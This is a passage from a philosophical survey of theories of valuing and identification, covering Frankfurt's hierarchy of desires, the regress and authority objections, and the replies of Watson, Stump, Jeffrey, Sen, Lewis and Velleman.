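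Taylor's main example is a man who eats too much cake. He may see himself as fighting degradation, or he may be talked into thinking only about cholesterol, weight and being able to climb stairs. His goal is the same either way, but Taylor argued that the new view changes both his motivation for stopping and his experience of the struggle. Taylor therefore called strong evaluations "articulations". People try to put into words a confused sense of what matters to them, and doing so partly reshapes that sense. Their articulations can also be wrong, through self-deception or insensitivity.

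If this is right, reflecting in a cool moment helps form a person's values as well as uncovering them. The late-night viewer may say she is wasting her life or that she is tired at work, and the description she settles on may affect what she later values. An interviewer who suggests one of these descriptions has influenced her answer.

Taylor also denied that people create their values by choosing them. He discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance. Sartre thought the young man could only choose, without reasons to settle the matter. Taylor replied that the young man faces a dilemma because he already recognises both claims on him. If those claims had come from his own choice, he could end the dilemma by cancelling one of them.

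Watson and Taylor both thought that a person can feel guilty about something she sincerely judges to be all right. But Watson's valuational system has room for the swimmer's choice, while Taylor thought a mere weigher would lack the depth to be anyone's friend or lover. Even if Taylor was right, his claim is a poor guide to what a particular person values, because people have many plain preferences that are entirely their own. Calling something noble or base does not prove that a person values it that way either, since people use the same language for the leftover guilt that Watson wanted to exclude.

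### Embracing what one does not judge best

Watson came to think that his 1975 theory tied valuing too closely to judging good. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he pointed out that a person may judge something good without caring about it. She may also throw herself into something without compunction, simply because it is fun or thrilling, even though she doesn't judge it best. He called these perverse cases.

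These cases differ from weakness of will because the person is not divided. Suppose the late-night viewer has a brother who also watches until two. He agrees, calmly and sincerely, that going to bed would be better all things considered, but he loves these nights and doesn't regret them the next day. His motivational system has departed from his valuational system, as his sister's has, so the earlier account implies that neither of them is getting what they most want, which seems true only of her.

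One could defend the account by saying that he must really think watching is best, since he does it without regret. Watson saw that this would defeat the account's purpose, which was to explain which actions are a person's own by appealing to what she judges best. We would instead be inferring what she judges best from the actions that seem to be her own.

According to Perring, Watson's later work distinguished three things: motives whose force doesn't depend on what a person endorses or cares about, the things she cares about, and the things she values or endorses as a principle or end. Frankfurt still thought this too evaluative, and replied that people don't always need to assess their desires. The brother fits Watson's scheme as someone who cares about his late nights and values an early bedtime. It remains unclear whether a relative who wants to help him should be guided by what he cares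 about or by what he values. If she took his phone away at midnight because he had said that sleep was better, he could admit saying so and still fairly object.

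## The regress objection and Frankfurt's replies, 1971–1992

Watson's *Free Agency* offered a rival account of values and raised an objection that Frankfurt was still trying to answer in 1992. Philosophers usually call it the regress objection, but it combines two problems, and a theory may solve one without addressing the other.

The regress problem is that there seems to be no last order of desire. Applied to the woman with the phone, the argument goes like this:

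1. The woman's desire to sleep is not her own just because she has it, since she has the craving for videos too.
2. What makes it her own is a higher-order desire that it should be the one to move her.
3. A higher-order desire can do this only if it is her own.
4. So she needs a still higher desire in favour of that one, another in favour of the next, and so on without end.
5. Nobody has an endless series of desires.
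6. So none of her desires is her own.

If people do have some desires of their own, Frankfurt had to reject a premise, and the third looks the most doubtful. A signature makes a contract binding without itself needing to be signed. Perhaps a second-order volition can likewise make a desire the woman's own without itself needing endorsement. But a legal convention explains why signatures have this force, and Frankfurt would have to explain why second-order volitions have it, which is the authority problem. The woman's wish differs from her craving in what it is about, but that alone doesn't settle whether it represents her own standpoint.

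If Frankfurt had simply ruled that only first-order desires need endorsement, the series would stop at the second order, but he would have given no reason to treat second-order desires as authoritative. A hierarchy could also fail in the opposite way, with each level having authority over the one below but no level being final. In a legal system with no highest court, where everyone accepts each court's power to overrule the one below, a litigant could always appeal and no case would ever close.

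### The commitment that "resounds"

Frankfurt noticed the regress himself in 1971. He saw no theoretical limit to the orders of desire a person could form, and thought that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed one of the next order up. In his view, someone who kept forming higher-order desires in this way would be on the way to destroying himself as a person.

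Frankfurt argued that people can end the series of higher-order desires without doing so arbitrarily. In his example, a man wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, and wants this without reservation or conflict. If someone asks whether he also wants to have that second-order volition, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise. He has never considered it, but he isn't indifferent to it, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether we say that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it removes the point of asking about higher orders.

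But the choice between the explanations matters, because they reject different premises. If the commitment generates endless confirming desires, people do have an endless series of desires. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, considers accepting such a series, as some philosophers accept endless chains of reasons for a belief, but decides against it because people who kept forming higher-order desires would lose their sense of what they want. That is a good reason not to keep forming them, but Frankfurt's confirming desires are only implicit. The man at his desk doesn't have to go through them, just as someone who can count doesn't have to have gone through all the numbers. The real difficulty is that these desires all follow from his commitment, so they can't be what makes it his.

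If the commitment instead makes questions about higher orders pointless, the man needs nothing above his second-order volition, and premise 3 is false. Frankfurt must then explain what decisiveness adds to a desire that would otherwise need endorsement.

### A wanton one level up

Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions. Suppose the late-night viewer wants her desire for sleep to move her, because she likes to think of herself as sensible. She also wants her desire for videos to move her, because she likes to think of herself as spontaneous. If she doesn't care which of these second-order volitions prevails, she is in the same position as Frankfurt's wanton addict, one level higher. Watson concluded that second-order volitions only add to the number of competing desires, and that the same can happen at every higher order.

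Frankfurt would probably say that a woman divided in this way has no second-order volition, because she has no overall preference about her will. But Watson's question also applies when nothing opposes the wish. She might notice an unopposed wish to be sensible and still not care about it. In his 1982 introduction to *Free Will*, Watson concluded that higher-order desires can't explain identification, because they have no special authority unless the person already identifies with them.

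Watson thought that Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment didn't help. If a decisive commitment is merely a refusal to consider higher orders, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something more, the commitment makes the desire a person's own, and the order of the desire doesn't matter. The commitment could even be to an action, such as going to bed.

Frankfurt's man stops because he has no reservations, not on a whim, so the charge of arbitrariness is a little harsh. But it is easy to have no reservations. A guest at a New Year's party may wholeheartedly resolve at midnight to become someone driven by a love of Greek, and have forgotten about it by the third of January. His commitment ended the regress, since no further question remained for him at midnight, but nobody would infer that Greek was what he really wanted.

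### Why look for the person upstairs?

Watson asked what connects a higher-order desire to the person who has it. Irving Thalberg, in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), asked why we should identify ourselves with our higher-order volitions. Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, credits him with the most forceful version of this objection. She quotes Thalberg's suggestion, made with Freud in mind, that people's "darker, savage, and nonrational aspects" matter at least as much as the rest of them. If so, someone who acts on a savage desire against her second-order volition may be doing what she really wants.

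The title of Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the Split-level Self* (1986) describes the picture under attack. Ralf Stoecker, whom Peeters quotes, wrote more bluntly of "glaring favouritism" towards the higher parts of the soul.

A man who runs his family's firm may want loyalty to it to govern his working life, with no reservations that he knows of, yet dread every Monday and be cheerful only when repairing boats. If his real self is the higher level, the dread is an intrusion. But the loyalty could as easily have come from outside, from a father who never considered any other future for him. Thalberg's objection doesn't show that it did. Nor does the psychological importance of a desire make it a person's own, since a phobia can shape someone's whole life without being something she wants or values. Still, Frankfurt needs a reason to side with the loyalty, and a second-order desire in its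 favor is not enough.

### Checking a sum

Frankfurt answered Watson in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). In a passage Peeters quotes, he conceded that his earlier account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He still argued, by comparison with arithmetic, that stopping at such a commitment is not arbitrary.

Frankfurt argued that a person can stop evaluating her desires when she has no conflict or doubt that another evaluation might bring out. Similarly, someone checking a sum could go on indefinitely, and no rule of arithmetic determines which check should be the last. But she has a good reason to stop once her results agree and she doesn't expect further checks to produce a different one.

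This improves on the 1971 reply because it shows how a series can be endless in principle although nobody has any reason to continue it. It also lets Frankfurt respond to the case of the New Year's guest, who had no doubts at midnight but could reasonably have expected some by the third of January.

The comparison with arithmetic does less to explain why the result should have authority. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, so agreement between several checks is evidence that the answer is right. Frankfurt held instead that a person's decision in favour of a desire makes the desire fully her own, and that in deciding she "constitutes" herself. But if the decision creates the fact, there was no earlier fact for her evaluations to be right about, and their agreement isn't evidence of one. If there was an earlier fact, something other than the decision must have made it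 so. Frankfurt could say that agreement matters because a decision she is likely to reverse settles very little. Her desire would then be her own because her support for it is stable, but many people are stably attached to things that others talked them into, so stability doesn't seem to be enough.

Wholeheartedness is Frankfurt's term for being undivided in one's higher-order attitudes. A wholehearted person may still have unwelcome cravings. On his view, identification ends her inner conflict about which desire should move her, and the remaining conflict is between her and the unwelcome desire. A woman who struggles every night to put down her phone is wholehearted if she never doubts that she wants to resist the craving, while one who puts it down easily but keeps half wishing she were less sensible is ambivalent, Frankfurt's term for the opposite condition. Critics dispute whether ambivalence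 is always a defect.

Peeters, writing in a student philosophy journal, argues that this type of identification is too strong a criterion for being a person. He thinks people who always had to be ready to investigate their own wills would become obsessive about self-control, stop trusting themselves and forget to act. This seems unfair to Frankfurt, who said in 1971 that some people are kind without forethought, and whose arithmetic example is about when to stop checking.

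Peeters is more persuasive about another of Frankfurt's examples, a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a spiteful desire to injure him. Frankfurt thought the man could make the spite external to himself by siding with the compliment. Peeters changes the man into a student whose rival has received a better grade. It is then natural to suspect that the student sides with the compliment because he doesn't want anyone, including himself, to see him as a bad loser, and that his decision shows how he would like to appear.

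Peeters concludes that anyone who becomes a person by identifying with some desires and disowning others is deceiving himself. This goes too far, because the student can admit his jealousy and still refuse to act on it. Frankfurt had similarly replied to another critic that identification does not require repressing a desire, that is, hiding it in the unconscious. But the example does show that vanity can lie behind a settled decision, so a decision does not prove that the attitude it favours is more a person's own than the one it rejects.

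### Satisfaction

By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt accepted that his account of identification had not removed the threat of a regress. A decision is an act, and if a person's act or attitude makes a desire her own, one can ask what makes that act or attitude her own. He therefore looked for a condition that involves no further act or attitude, which he called satisfaction.

Frankfurt defines satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists only in the absence of any tendency or inclination to change its condition. A satisfied person need not believe that her condition is satisfactory, approve of it or intend to keep it. She need not think it the best one possible, and she might accept a change if it came. Because satisfaction doesn't require her to do anything, it involves no further act that would need endorsement.

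Enríquez (2017), in *Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity*, traces how Frankfurt's account shifted, under pressure from critics, from acts that people control directly, such as decisive commitments, to necessities that they impose on themselves but can hardly control. The doctoral dissertation *Identification and Autonomy* argues that his idea of identification became so broad that it no longer picked out the desires internal to a person. Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction is a good test of this charge, because exhausted, apathetic and depressed people may lack any urge to change, just as contented people do.

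Exhaustion is the easiest of these for Frankfurt to exclude. At two in the morning the woman may be too tired to wish she were different, but the wish returns when she wakes. People keep many tendencies while asleep or worn out, so Frankfurt can say that she still has an inclination to change and is not satisfied.

Apathy is a harder case. Suppose that after five years of broken resolutions the viewer gives up, and her wish to be rid of the craving disappears permanently. She no longer has any inclination to change. Peeters objects that a satisfied person with no interest in changing her condition comes very close to Frankfurt's wanton. But Frankfurt intended satisfaction to support a higher-order desire, not to replace one. In Peeters's own illustration, a woman who has recovered from a marijuana addiction is satisfied with her rejection of the drug. The viewer who has given up has no such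 attitude left to be satisfied with. She has become a wanton about the videos, so Frankfurt doesn't have to say that the craving is now her own.

Frankfurt has no similar defence against some cases of depression. A depressed widower, for example, wants to be left alone, and he wants that desire to govern his days. He turns down every invitation. He has no competing desire at any level, because depression has taken away the energy with which he would have resisted. By Frankfurt's definition, he is therefore satisfied with his higher-order desire. Peeters takes this type of objection from David Velleman, who pointed out that people may lack the will to change because of a psychic force that we would usually regard as alien to them.

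Frankfurt did require that the absence of any push to change be neither deliberately contrived nor "wantonly unselfconscious", so a person can't be satisfied merely because she has never noticed her condition. Peeters, following Rostbøll, asks how an absence can be reflective if satisfaction doesn't require a person to do anything. Frankfurt could answer that someone who has read a contract and raised no objection differs from someone who never read it, although neither has objected. Frankfurt's requirement still doesn't exclude the widower. He has looked at his life, but depression affects what he sees there as well as his energy for changing it. Frankfurt could exclude him by requiring undistorted reflection, but that would be a condition on how well a person reasons, which is much more than the absence of a push to change.

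The objection applies only to depressed people whose illness has also removed their wish not to be depressed. Stump notes that even very apathetic or severely depressed people can have this wish, and anyone who has it is not satisfied. But when people have lost the wish, we should be least willing to treat their acquiescence as their own.

Peeters also argues that satisfaction is too passive to fit the rest of Frankfurt's philosophy, which makes activity the core of autonomy. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a chapter on Frankfurt's account, suggests that critics often miss his aim, which was to draw attention to avoiding passivity in how people care about what they care about. This is a fair correction, since people can be satisfied without being passive. A woman who has been happily married for thirty years doesn't keep deciding to be married, but her lack of any urge to leave doesn't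 merely happen to her. However, she differs from the widower because she cares about her husband, and the definition of satisfaction doesn't mention caring.

### Stump's repair

Stump had proposed a different solution four years before *The Faintest Passion*, after reading Frankfurt's 1987 essay in typescript. She kept his orders of desire but, drawing on Thomas Aquinas, gave the intellect a role in forming them. Aquinas held that a person wills something only if her intellect represents it, under some description, as good to pursue. Stump concluded that a person has a second-order volition in favour of a first-order volition only if her intellect represents that first-order volition as good. The person's reasoning can be hasty, invalid or unconscious, as long as she would give it if asked to explain herself.

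Stump used this condition to stop the regress. Suppose the woman reasons that sleep would be good, and so wants her desire for sleep to move her. If someone asks whether she wants to have this second-order volition, she has to consider whether it is good to want her desire for sleep to prevail. According to Stump, that depends on whether it is good for the desire to prevail, which depends on whether sleep is good. So to answer the third-order question, she only has to go over her original reasoning. She keeps the volition if she confirms that reasoning and gives it up if she rejects it. The same is true of questions about any higher order.

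This is a plausible account of many doubts people have about their own wishes. If the woman suspects she picked up her wish to stop watching from articles about productivity, she can ask whether the articles were right about sleep without forming a view about the wish itself.

Stump allowed one main exception. A man from a Southern Baptist family gives up his childhood religion and joins a sailing club where people drink beer after races. He no longer thinks that drinking is wrong, but he still feels guilty and has a second-order desire to be someone who wills not to drink. He therefore has a third-order desire to be rid of that second-order desire. Stump regarded the third-order desire as a temporary measure, needed because the second-order desire has not yet caught up with his reasoning. If he returned to his old beliefs, he would stop trying to suppress the second-order desire and would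 not need a fourth-order one. She concluded that people have two or three orders of desire at most.

The weak step in Stump's argument is her claim that wanting a desire is good exactly when the desire itself is good. An insomniac judges that sleep is good, and wants his desire for sleep to prevail over his restless wish to get up and read. He also notices that wanting this so badly keeps him awake, and he wishes he could stop wanting it. He has this third-order desire while still accepting his reasoning about sleep. So people probably have more independent third-order desires than Stump allowed. This doesn't bring back the regress, however, because the insomniac has a particular reason for his third-order desire and doesn't need to form a fourth-order one.

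Stump answered Thalberg with a variation on the biblical story of Tamar, whose half-brother Amnon raped her. In Stump's version, Tamar bears a son who grows to look just like Amnon. She wants to cherish the boy but feels revulsion at his face, and one day she hits him for no reason. Afterwards she might tell herself that she loves her son and lost control, or she might accept that she hates him. Stump agreed with Thalberg that Tamar can identify with the darker desire. But Tamar feels the revulsion whether or not she repents, and only the unrepentant Tamar has a second-order volition that accepts it. Stump concluded that Thalberg's cases support Frankfurt, because a savage desire represents what someone really wants only when she sides with it.

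One can still ask why her siding with a desire should matter so much. Stump answered that second-order volitions express a person's reasoning, and that the ability to reason is essential to her in a way no other part of her character is. Tamar could still be a person if she lost her emotions or became apathetic through depression, but not if she lost her ability to reason, which would also leave her unable to have personal relationships.

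But even if nobody can be a person without reasoning, it doesn't follow that the products of a person's reasoning are more her own than her other attitudes. Every person can reason, and Tamar's grief and revulsion are surely part of what makes her the particular person she is. Stump also set a low standard for the reasoning. She described the unrepentant Tamar's reason as having "rationalized" the rejection of the boy, so the approval could be an excuse Tamar made up after hitting him. A stricter standard would rule out excuses, but it would also rule out many unreasonable values that people sincerely hold.

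### Which problem each reply solves

Decisive commitment, as Frankfurt described it in 1971, solves neither the regress problem nor the authority problem, because it ends the series of higher-order desires without showing why it should end there. His comparison with a sum partly answers the regress objection by giving a reason to stop evaluating, but one can still ask whether the decision that follows is the person's own. Satisfaction solves the regress problem because it is an absence, and an absence needs no endorsement. It does not solve the authority problem, because the widower's wish to be left alone passes the test as easily as a contented person's wish does.

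Stump's account also solves the regress problem, and only hers gives a reason why second-order volitions have authority, but that reason doesn't depend on their being second-order. The woman's judgment that sleep is worth more than another video comes from the same reasoning as her wish for the desire for sleep to win, so it has the same claim to be her own. This is very close to Watson's 1975 position that a person's standpoint consists of her judgments about what is worth doing.

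## Formal versions of endorsement: Jeffrey, Sen and Lewis, 1974–1989

Frankfurt's critics asked why a higher-order desire should count for more than a lower one. Decision theorists and economists had a simpler problem. Their theories gave each person a single ranking of outcomes, but the woman who watches videos until 2 a.m. and wishes she didn't want to seems to have two rankings.

### A preference that one prefers to have

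The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested a way to represent both in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). In his decision theory, people have preferences among propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. Someone who prefers smoking to abstaining would rather it were true that he smokes. The statement that he has this preference is also true or false, so he can have a preference about that as well.

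Jeffrey wrote "*A* pref *B*" for a preference for *A* over *B*. If *S* is the proposition that a man smokes, a smoker's preference is *S* pref not-*S*. He may also wish he had the opposite preference:

(not-*S* pref *S*) pref (*S* pref not-*S*)

A person can have both preferences at once, because one is about smoking and the other is about preferring to smoke. The brackets can be nested further, so the notation allows for third-order and higher preferences without requiring anyone to have them.

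This smoker differs somewhat from Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who also has a desire to refrain. A preference is the overall result of such competing desires, so the notation shows only that the smoker prefers smoking overall.

Jeffrey's theory also restricts when the two preferences can conflict. It scores a proposition by averaging the values of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the smoker is fairly sure, but not certain, which preference he has. With invented figures:

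| | Probability | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 80% | 5 |
| He prefers smoking, but abstains | 15% | 1 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 5% | 9 |

Smoking scores 5. Abstaining scores 3, because the smoker usually still longs for a cigarette when he abstains. So he prefers to smoke. But preferring to abstain scores 9, while preferring to smoke scores about 4.4, so he would rather have the preference for abstaining.

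If he were certain to do whatever he preferred, the middle row would disappear. He would then abstain exactly when he preferred to, so abstaining and preferring to abstain would have the same score, and he could not rank smoking above abstaining while ranking a preference for abstaining above a preference for smoking. The conflict therefore depends on his being able to abstain while still wanting to smoke. Most smokers can do this, but it also means that the second-order preference need not involve any disapproval of wanting to smoke. This man may want to prefer abstaining only because giving up would then be comfortable.

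### Ranking whole orderings

The economist Amartya Sen complained, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. Someone who had no use for distinctions between these things, he added, "must be a bit of a fool". In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) proposed that people can also rank the orderings themselves, and he called the result a meta-ranking. A meta-ranking can express a morality, since a moral view can grade many possible orderings and not just name the best one. It can also express a wish, such as wanting to like vegetarian food more or to enjoy smoking less.

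Suppose that at half past one the woman with the phone can keep watching, read a novel or go to sleep. Leaving out ties, she could rank these options in six ways. The table lists the six rankings from the one she would most like to have to the one she would least like to have.

| Her meta-ranking | Ordering, from best to worst | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleep, read, watch | She goes to bed, and picks up a novel if she can't sleep |
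| 2 | Read, sleep, watch | She stays up, but for a novel |
| 3 | Sleep, watch, read | She goes to bed, and picks up the phone if she can't sleep |
| 4 | Read, watch, sleep | She stays up for a novel, or for the phone if she has no novel |
| 5 | Watch, sleep, read | She stays up for the phone, and sleeps if the battery dies |
| 6 | Watch, read, sleep | She stays up for the phone, and reads if the battery dies |

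When all three options are open, she watches, and when the battery dies, she sleeps. These choices reveal the ordering watch, sleep, read, which she ranks fifth in the table. The ordering she ranks first agrees with it on only one point, that sleep is better than reading.

The meta-ranking contains more than a second-order volition about tonight. If she only wants her desire for sleep to win, either ordering that puts sleep first would satisfy that volition. But she prefers the one in which she wouldn't turn to her phone if she couldn't sleep.

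More importantly, an ordering records which options a person prefers but not how strongly, so a woman who puts the phone down after an hour's struggle can have the same ordering as one who finds the videos boring. Even a complete meta-ranking of these options could not express the late-night viewer's original wish to be bored with the videos by midnight. Jeffrey's scores do better because they also measure how strong a preference is.

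Ten options can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so nobody could keep a complete meta-ranking of everyday options in her head. Sen didn't require a complete one. A person who knows only that she would rather have one ordering than another has a meta-ranking in his sense.

### What a ranking of rankings can settle

Writing endorsements down lets us check them for coherence. If the woman prefers having the first ordering in the table to having the second, the second to the fifth, and the fifth to the first, her meta-ranking is circular and can't guide anyone who wants to help her. Her first-order choices may still be consistent.

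A person's higher-level ranking can also guide changes in her lower-level preferences. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) follows Sen's suggestion but ranks the individual comparisons within an ordering, such as "sleep over reading", rather than whole orderings. Suppose the woman, who now prefers watching to sleep and sleep to reading, comes to prefer reading to watching. Her three comparisons then form a circle, so she has to drop one, and her higher-level ranking determines which. If she is more attached to "sleep over reading" than to "watching over sleep", she drops "watching over sleep" and ends up with sleep, read, watch, the ordering she most wanted. If she is more attached to "watching over sleep", she drops "sleep over reading" and ends up with read, watch, sleep, which she put fourth.

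Economists have since built meta-preferences into models of choice. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, considers an agent who cares about what her choice amounts to, given the alternatives, and not about its outcome. Choosing option *x* from a menu *A* has the value

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*A*))

where *v* scores options by the preference she thinks she should ideally have, and *r*(*A*) is the option on the menu with which she compares her choice. An agent whom Ji calls purely paternalistic compares it with the best option available, so she can feel guilt but never pride. A purely libertarian agent compares it with the worst, so she can feel pride but never guilt.

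Suppose the woman's ideal scores are 10 for sleep, 6 for reading and 0 for watching. If she is paternalistic towards herself, going to sleep has a value of 0 and watching has a value of −10. If her sister takes the phone away, sleep still has a value of 0 and the worst she can do is read, which has a value of −4. She loses nothing and can no longer fail as badly. If she is libertarian, going to sleep has a value of 10 while the phone is within reach and only 4 once it has gone, because she has less to be proud of. So two women who agree about which preference is ideal could reasonably want opposite things from their sisters.

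Ji deliberately models a narrower attitude than Frankfurt's second-order desire. In this model, to "prefer a preference" is to prefer behaving as if one had it, which Ji distinguishes from caring about which desires someone has. A wife may be upset that her husband chose not to wash the dishes, or that he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. The model covers only the first case.

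None of these systems addresses the authority problem. The woman's meta-ranking is one more ranking, and the table would look the same whether she held it because she had thought about her life or because she felt guilty about being idle. She may also have several meta-rankings, since Sen allowed them to express moral views as well as personal wishes, and the ordering that would make her most useful to her family need not be the one that would make her happiest. Any reason for treating one of them as the criterion of her real values would have to come from outside the formalism.

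### Desiring to desire

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the philosopher David Lewis tried to define value itself in terms of second-order desires. His paper, reprinted as Lewis (1999), opens with an outline of the theory, on which something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then had to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

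Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire a drugged daze without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't desire it. He may also value a sober state of mind that he doesn't currently desire, because he wishes he did.

The idea predates Frankfurt. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces it to a paper Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge society. G. E. Moore attacked it in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", Moore argued, nobody who understood the words could wonder whether what we desire to desire is good, just as nobody can wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. But people can wonder about this, so he concluded that the definition is wrong.

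Moore's argument assumes that a correct definition is obvious, on reflection, to any competent speaker. Philosophers later gave up this assumption, which is why Lewis could revive the theory. Pigden thinks a modified version of Moore's argument still refutes it. This is a serious objection to a theory of what is good, but it matters less for a theory of what a person values, since someone can value something and wonder whether it is good.

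For that question, Frankfurt's physician is a more direct counterexample. He wants to want the drug, so on the simple definition he values it, which he plainly doesn't. Lewis could exclude him by counting only desires that people want to have for their own sake, because the physician wants the craving as a means to understanding his patients. But a man may want to love opera simply because he would like to be that sort of person. He seems to value being an opera lover, and it is doubtful that he already values opera.

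Lewis stopped at the second order, and his definition gives a good reason to. If valuing is desiring to desire, a third-order desire is a desire to value something, and wanting to value a thing is different from valuing it. Someone who has just joined a religious community may want to value humility and know that she doesn't yet. But a critic can make the same point one level down, and say that a desire to desire something is only a wish to care about it. Lewis's reason for stopping therefore works only for readers who already accept that valuing begins at the second order.

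Lewis's definition also makes the connection between value and action fairly loose. People don't always desire what they desire to desire, so someone can value a thing and have no inclination to pursue it. In his paper for the symposium, Michael Smith argued that a person who judges something desirable but is not at all moved by it must be irrational in some way, for example through depression. He wasn't sure that Lewis's theory made the connection that close.

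### Ideal conditions, and people who would still disagree

For Lewis, a person is in ideal conditions for valuing something when she has full imaginative acquaintance with it, meaning that she imagines as vividly and thoroughly as possible what it would be like for the thing to be real. This differs from Watson's "cool moment" because imagining something so vividly may stir strong feelings. At half past one the woman can easily imagine the next video but can only faintly imagine the seven o'clock alarm. Lewis would have her imagine both fully. If she would then want to want sleep, she is disposed to value it, even if she has never thought about it.

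The same condition can distort a person's view of some things. A reader who has thoroughly imagined every turn of a thriller may no longer want to read it, or see why she should. The philosopher Peter Railton's formula, which Murphy (1999) quotes, avoids this problem by identifying a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation while fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. A fully informed reader could still want her uninformed self to want to read the thriller.

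Choosing between Lewis's conditions and Railton's is itself an evaluation. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that conditions such as full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to think are meta-preferences. A woman who trusts her spontaneous reactions more than her deliberations could reject all three. So an ideal condition can explain why some of her second-order desires count for more than others, but only if she or someone else has already accepted it.

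Lewis used "we" to mean, roughly, the speaker and those who share the speaker's dispositions to value. If all human beings would come to value the same things under ideal conditions, "we" includes everyone. If they wouldn't, his theory makes value relative. Suppose the woman would come to value rest after imagining it fully, while her brother, who loves his late nights, would not. When she calls rest a value, she is talking about people who share her dispositions, so her brother can deny that it is one without contradicting her.

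Lewis wrote that his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that it comes "too close for comfort". He accepted that if a true value had to attract anyone who fully imagined it, whatever her dispositions, then strictly speaking there would be no values, though the word could still apply loosely to the things that come closest.

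Lewis's theory makes value relative to a group, which doesn't help when the disagreement is within one person. If the woman would still approve of her late nights every Saturday and condemn them every Monday, however vividly she imagined the alternatives, the theory doesn't determine whether she really values them.

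## Replies from the theory of action: Velleman and Bratman, 1992–2007

The formal theories left open why any one of a person's rankings should have authority over the others. In the 1990s two American philosophers of action, David Velleman and Michael Bratman, asked what role an attitude plays in a person's thinking rather than how high it ranks. On this approach, an attitude can have authority because of its role, just as the chair of a meeting can close a discussion even if she is the most junior person in the room.

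### Finding the agent

Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, started from what he called the standard story of action, in which a desire and a belief together cause a person's behaviour. The late-night viewer wants to see the next video, believes that a swipe will bring it up, and swipes. Velleman thought this story left her out, because events occur in her and then her thumb moves, but she doesn't seem to do anything. He accepted that some behaviour is like this, as when an addict's craving takes him to his dealer or a man offends a friend out of a resentment he hasn't noticed.

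Velleman thought that a person takes part in her full-blooded actions, but not by stepping in from outside the chain of causes. He wanted to find something among her mental states that plays the role we attribute to her, much as philosophers of mind look for the mind in the workings of the body.

According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, Velleman reasoned that a deliberating person reviews her motives, so whatever plays her role must direct the review and can't be one of the motives under review. She might reject any motive she reviews, and something she might reject can't be what identifies her with a motive. If she did reject it, something else would be directing the review and would have a better claim to play her role.

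This excludes Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Velleman thought it also excluded Watson's values, because people can be alienated from their values. Watson could reply that a principle a person sincerely repudiates is no longer one of her values. Velleman could then ask what does the repudiating.

Velleman's own candidate for the motive that plays the agent's role was the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can't review this desire without relying on it, because asking whether to be guided by reasons is already looking for reasons. A man who is tired of being sensible and resolves to be impulsive on holiday still thinks he has a good reason to be impulsive. A person could suppress the desire only by giving up deliberation, and with it the capacity to be an agent.

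The desire to act in accordance with reasons affects what people do by adding its force to the motives that reasons support. Suppose, with invented figures, that the woman's craving to keep watching has a strength of 5 and her wish to sleep a strength of 4. The craving would win if nothing else were involved. But if she judges that the reasons favour sleep, this desire might add 3 to that side, and she goes to bed. If the craving had a strength of 9, she would keep watching, and it would be accurate to say that she had lost, because the motive that plays her part was on the losing side. So Velleman can explain why the unwilling addict says his craving overpowers him without using a hierarchy of desires.

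### A motive that everyone shares

Velleman's account solves the regress problem because no further motive has to approve of the desire to act in accordance with reasons. It also answers the authority problem better than Frankfurt's did, but it implies very little about what a particular person values. The viewer's brother, who loves his late nights, shares this desire with his sister and every other agent. Even if it is what is most truly his, nothing follows about how he values sleep or videos.

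In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) made a similar point against a theory of rationality. He argued that an inclination to do whatever reasons favour is empty without a criterion for what counts as a reason, much like an instruction to hunt for something described only as "the quarry".

Velleman's own criterion was that reasons are considerations that make an action intelligible to the person doing it. Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, describes the underlying motive as an aim of self-knowledge, which reinforces a person's desires to act in the ways that would best help her understand herself. This gives the theory some content, since different actions make sense to different people. The motive might also make people more consistent, and Dave Ward, writing about Velleman's later work, describes it as a drive towards self-consistency.

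However, the criterion seems to favour habits. If the woman has watched videos until two on four hundred nights, another late night is the easiest thing for her to understand, and an early bedtime might puzzle her. Velleman could reply that her self-understanding also includes her wish to be rested and her concern for her colleagues, but people often understand their lapses well.

Hussain raised the related doubt that being aware that a fact would help to explain an action seems different from being aware that it justifies the action. The woman's boredom explains why she watches an hour of videos, but she may not think it justifies watching them. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, makes a similar complaint about Velleman's account of autonomy. As Ally reads him, Velleman thinks people act autonomously when they act in line with their awareness of their strongest motives. Ally argues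 that this doesn't amount to genuine self-determination. A woman who knows that the craving is her strongest motive, and acts accordingly, could meet this condition while wishing she were different.

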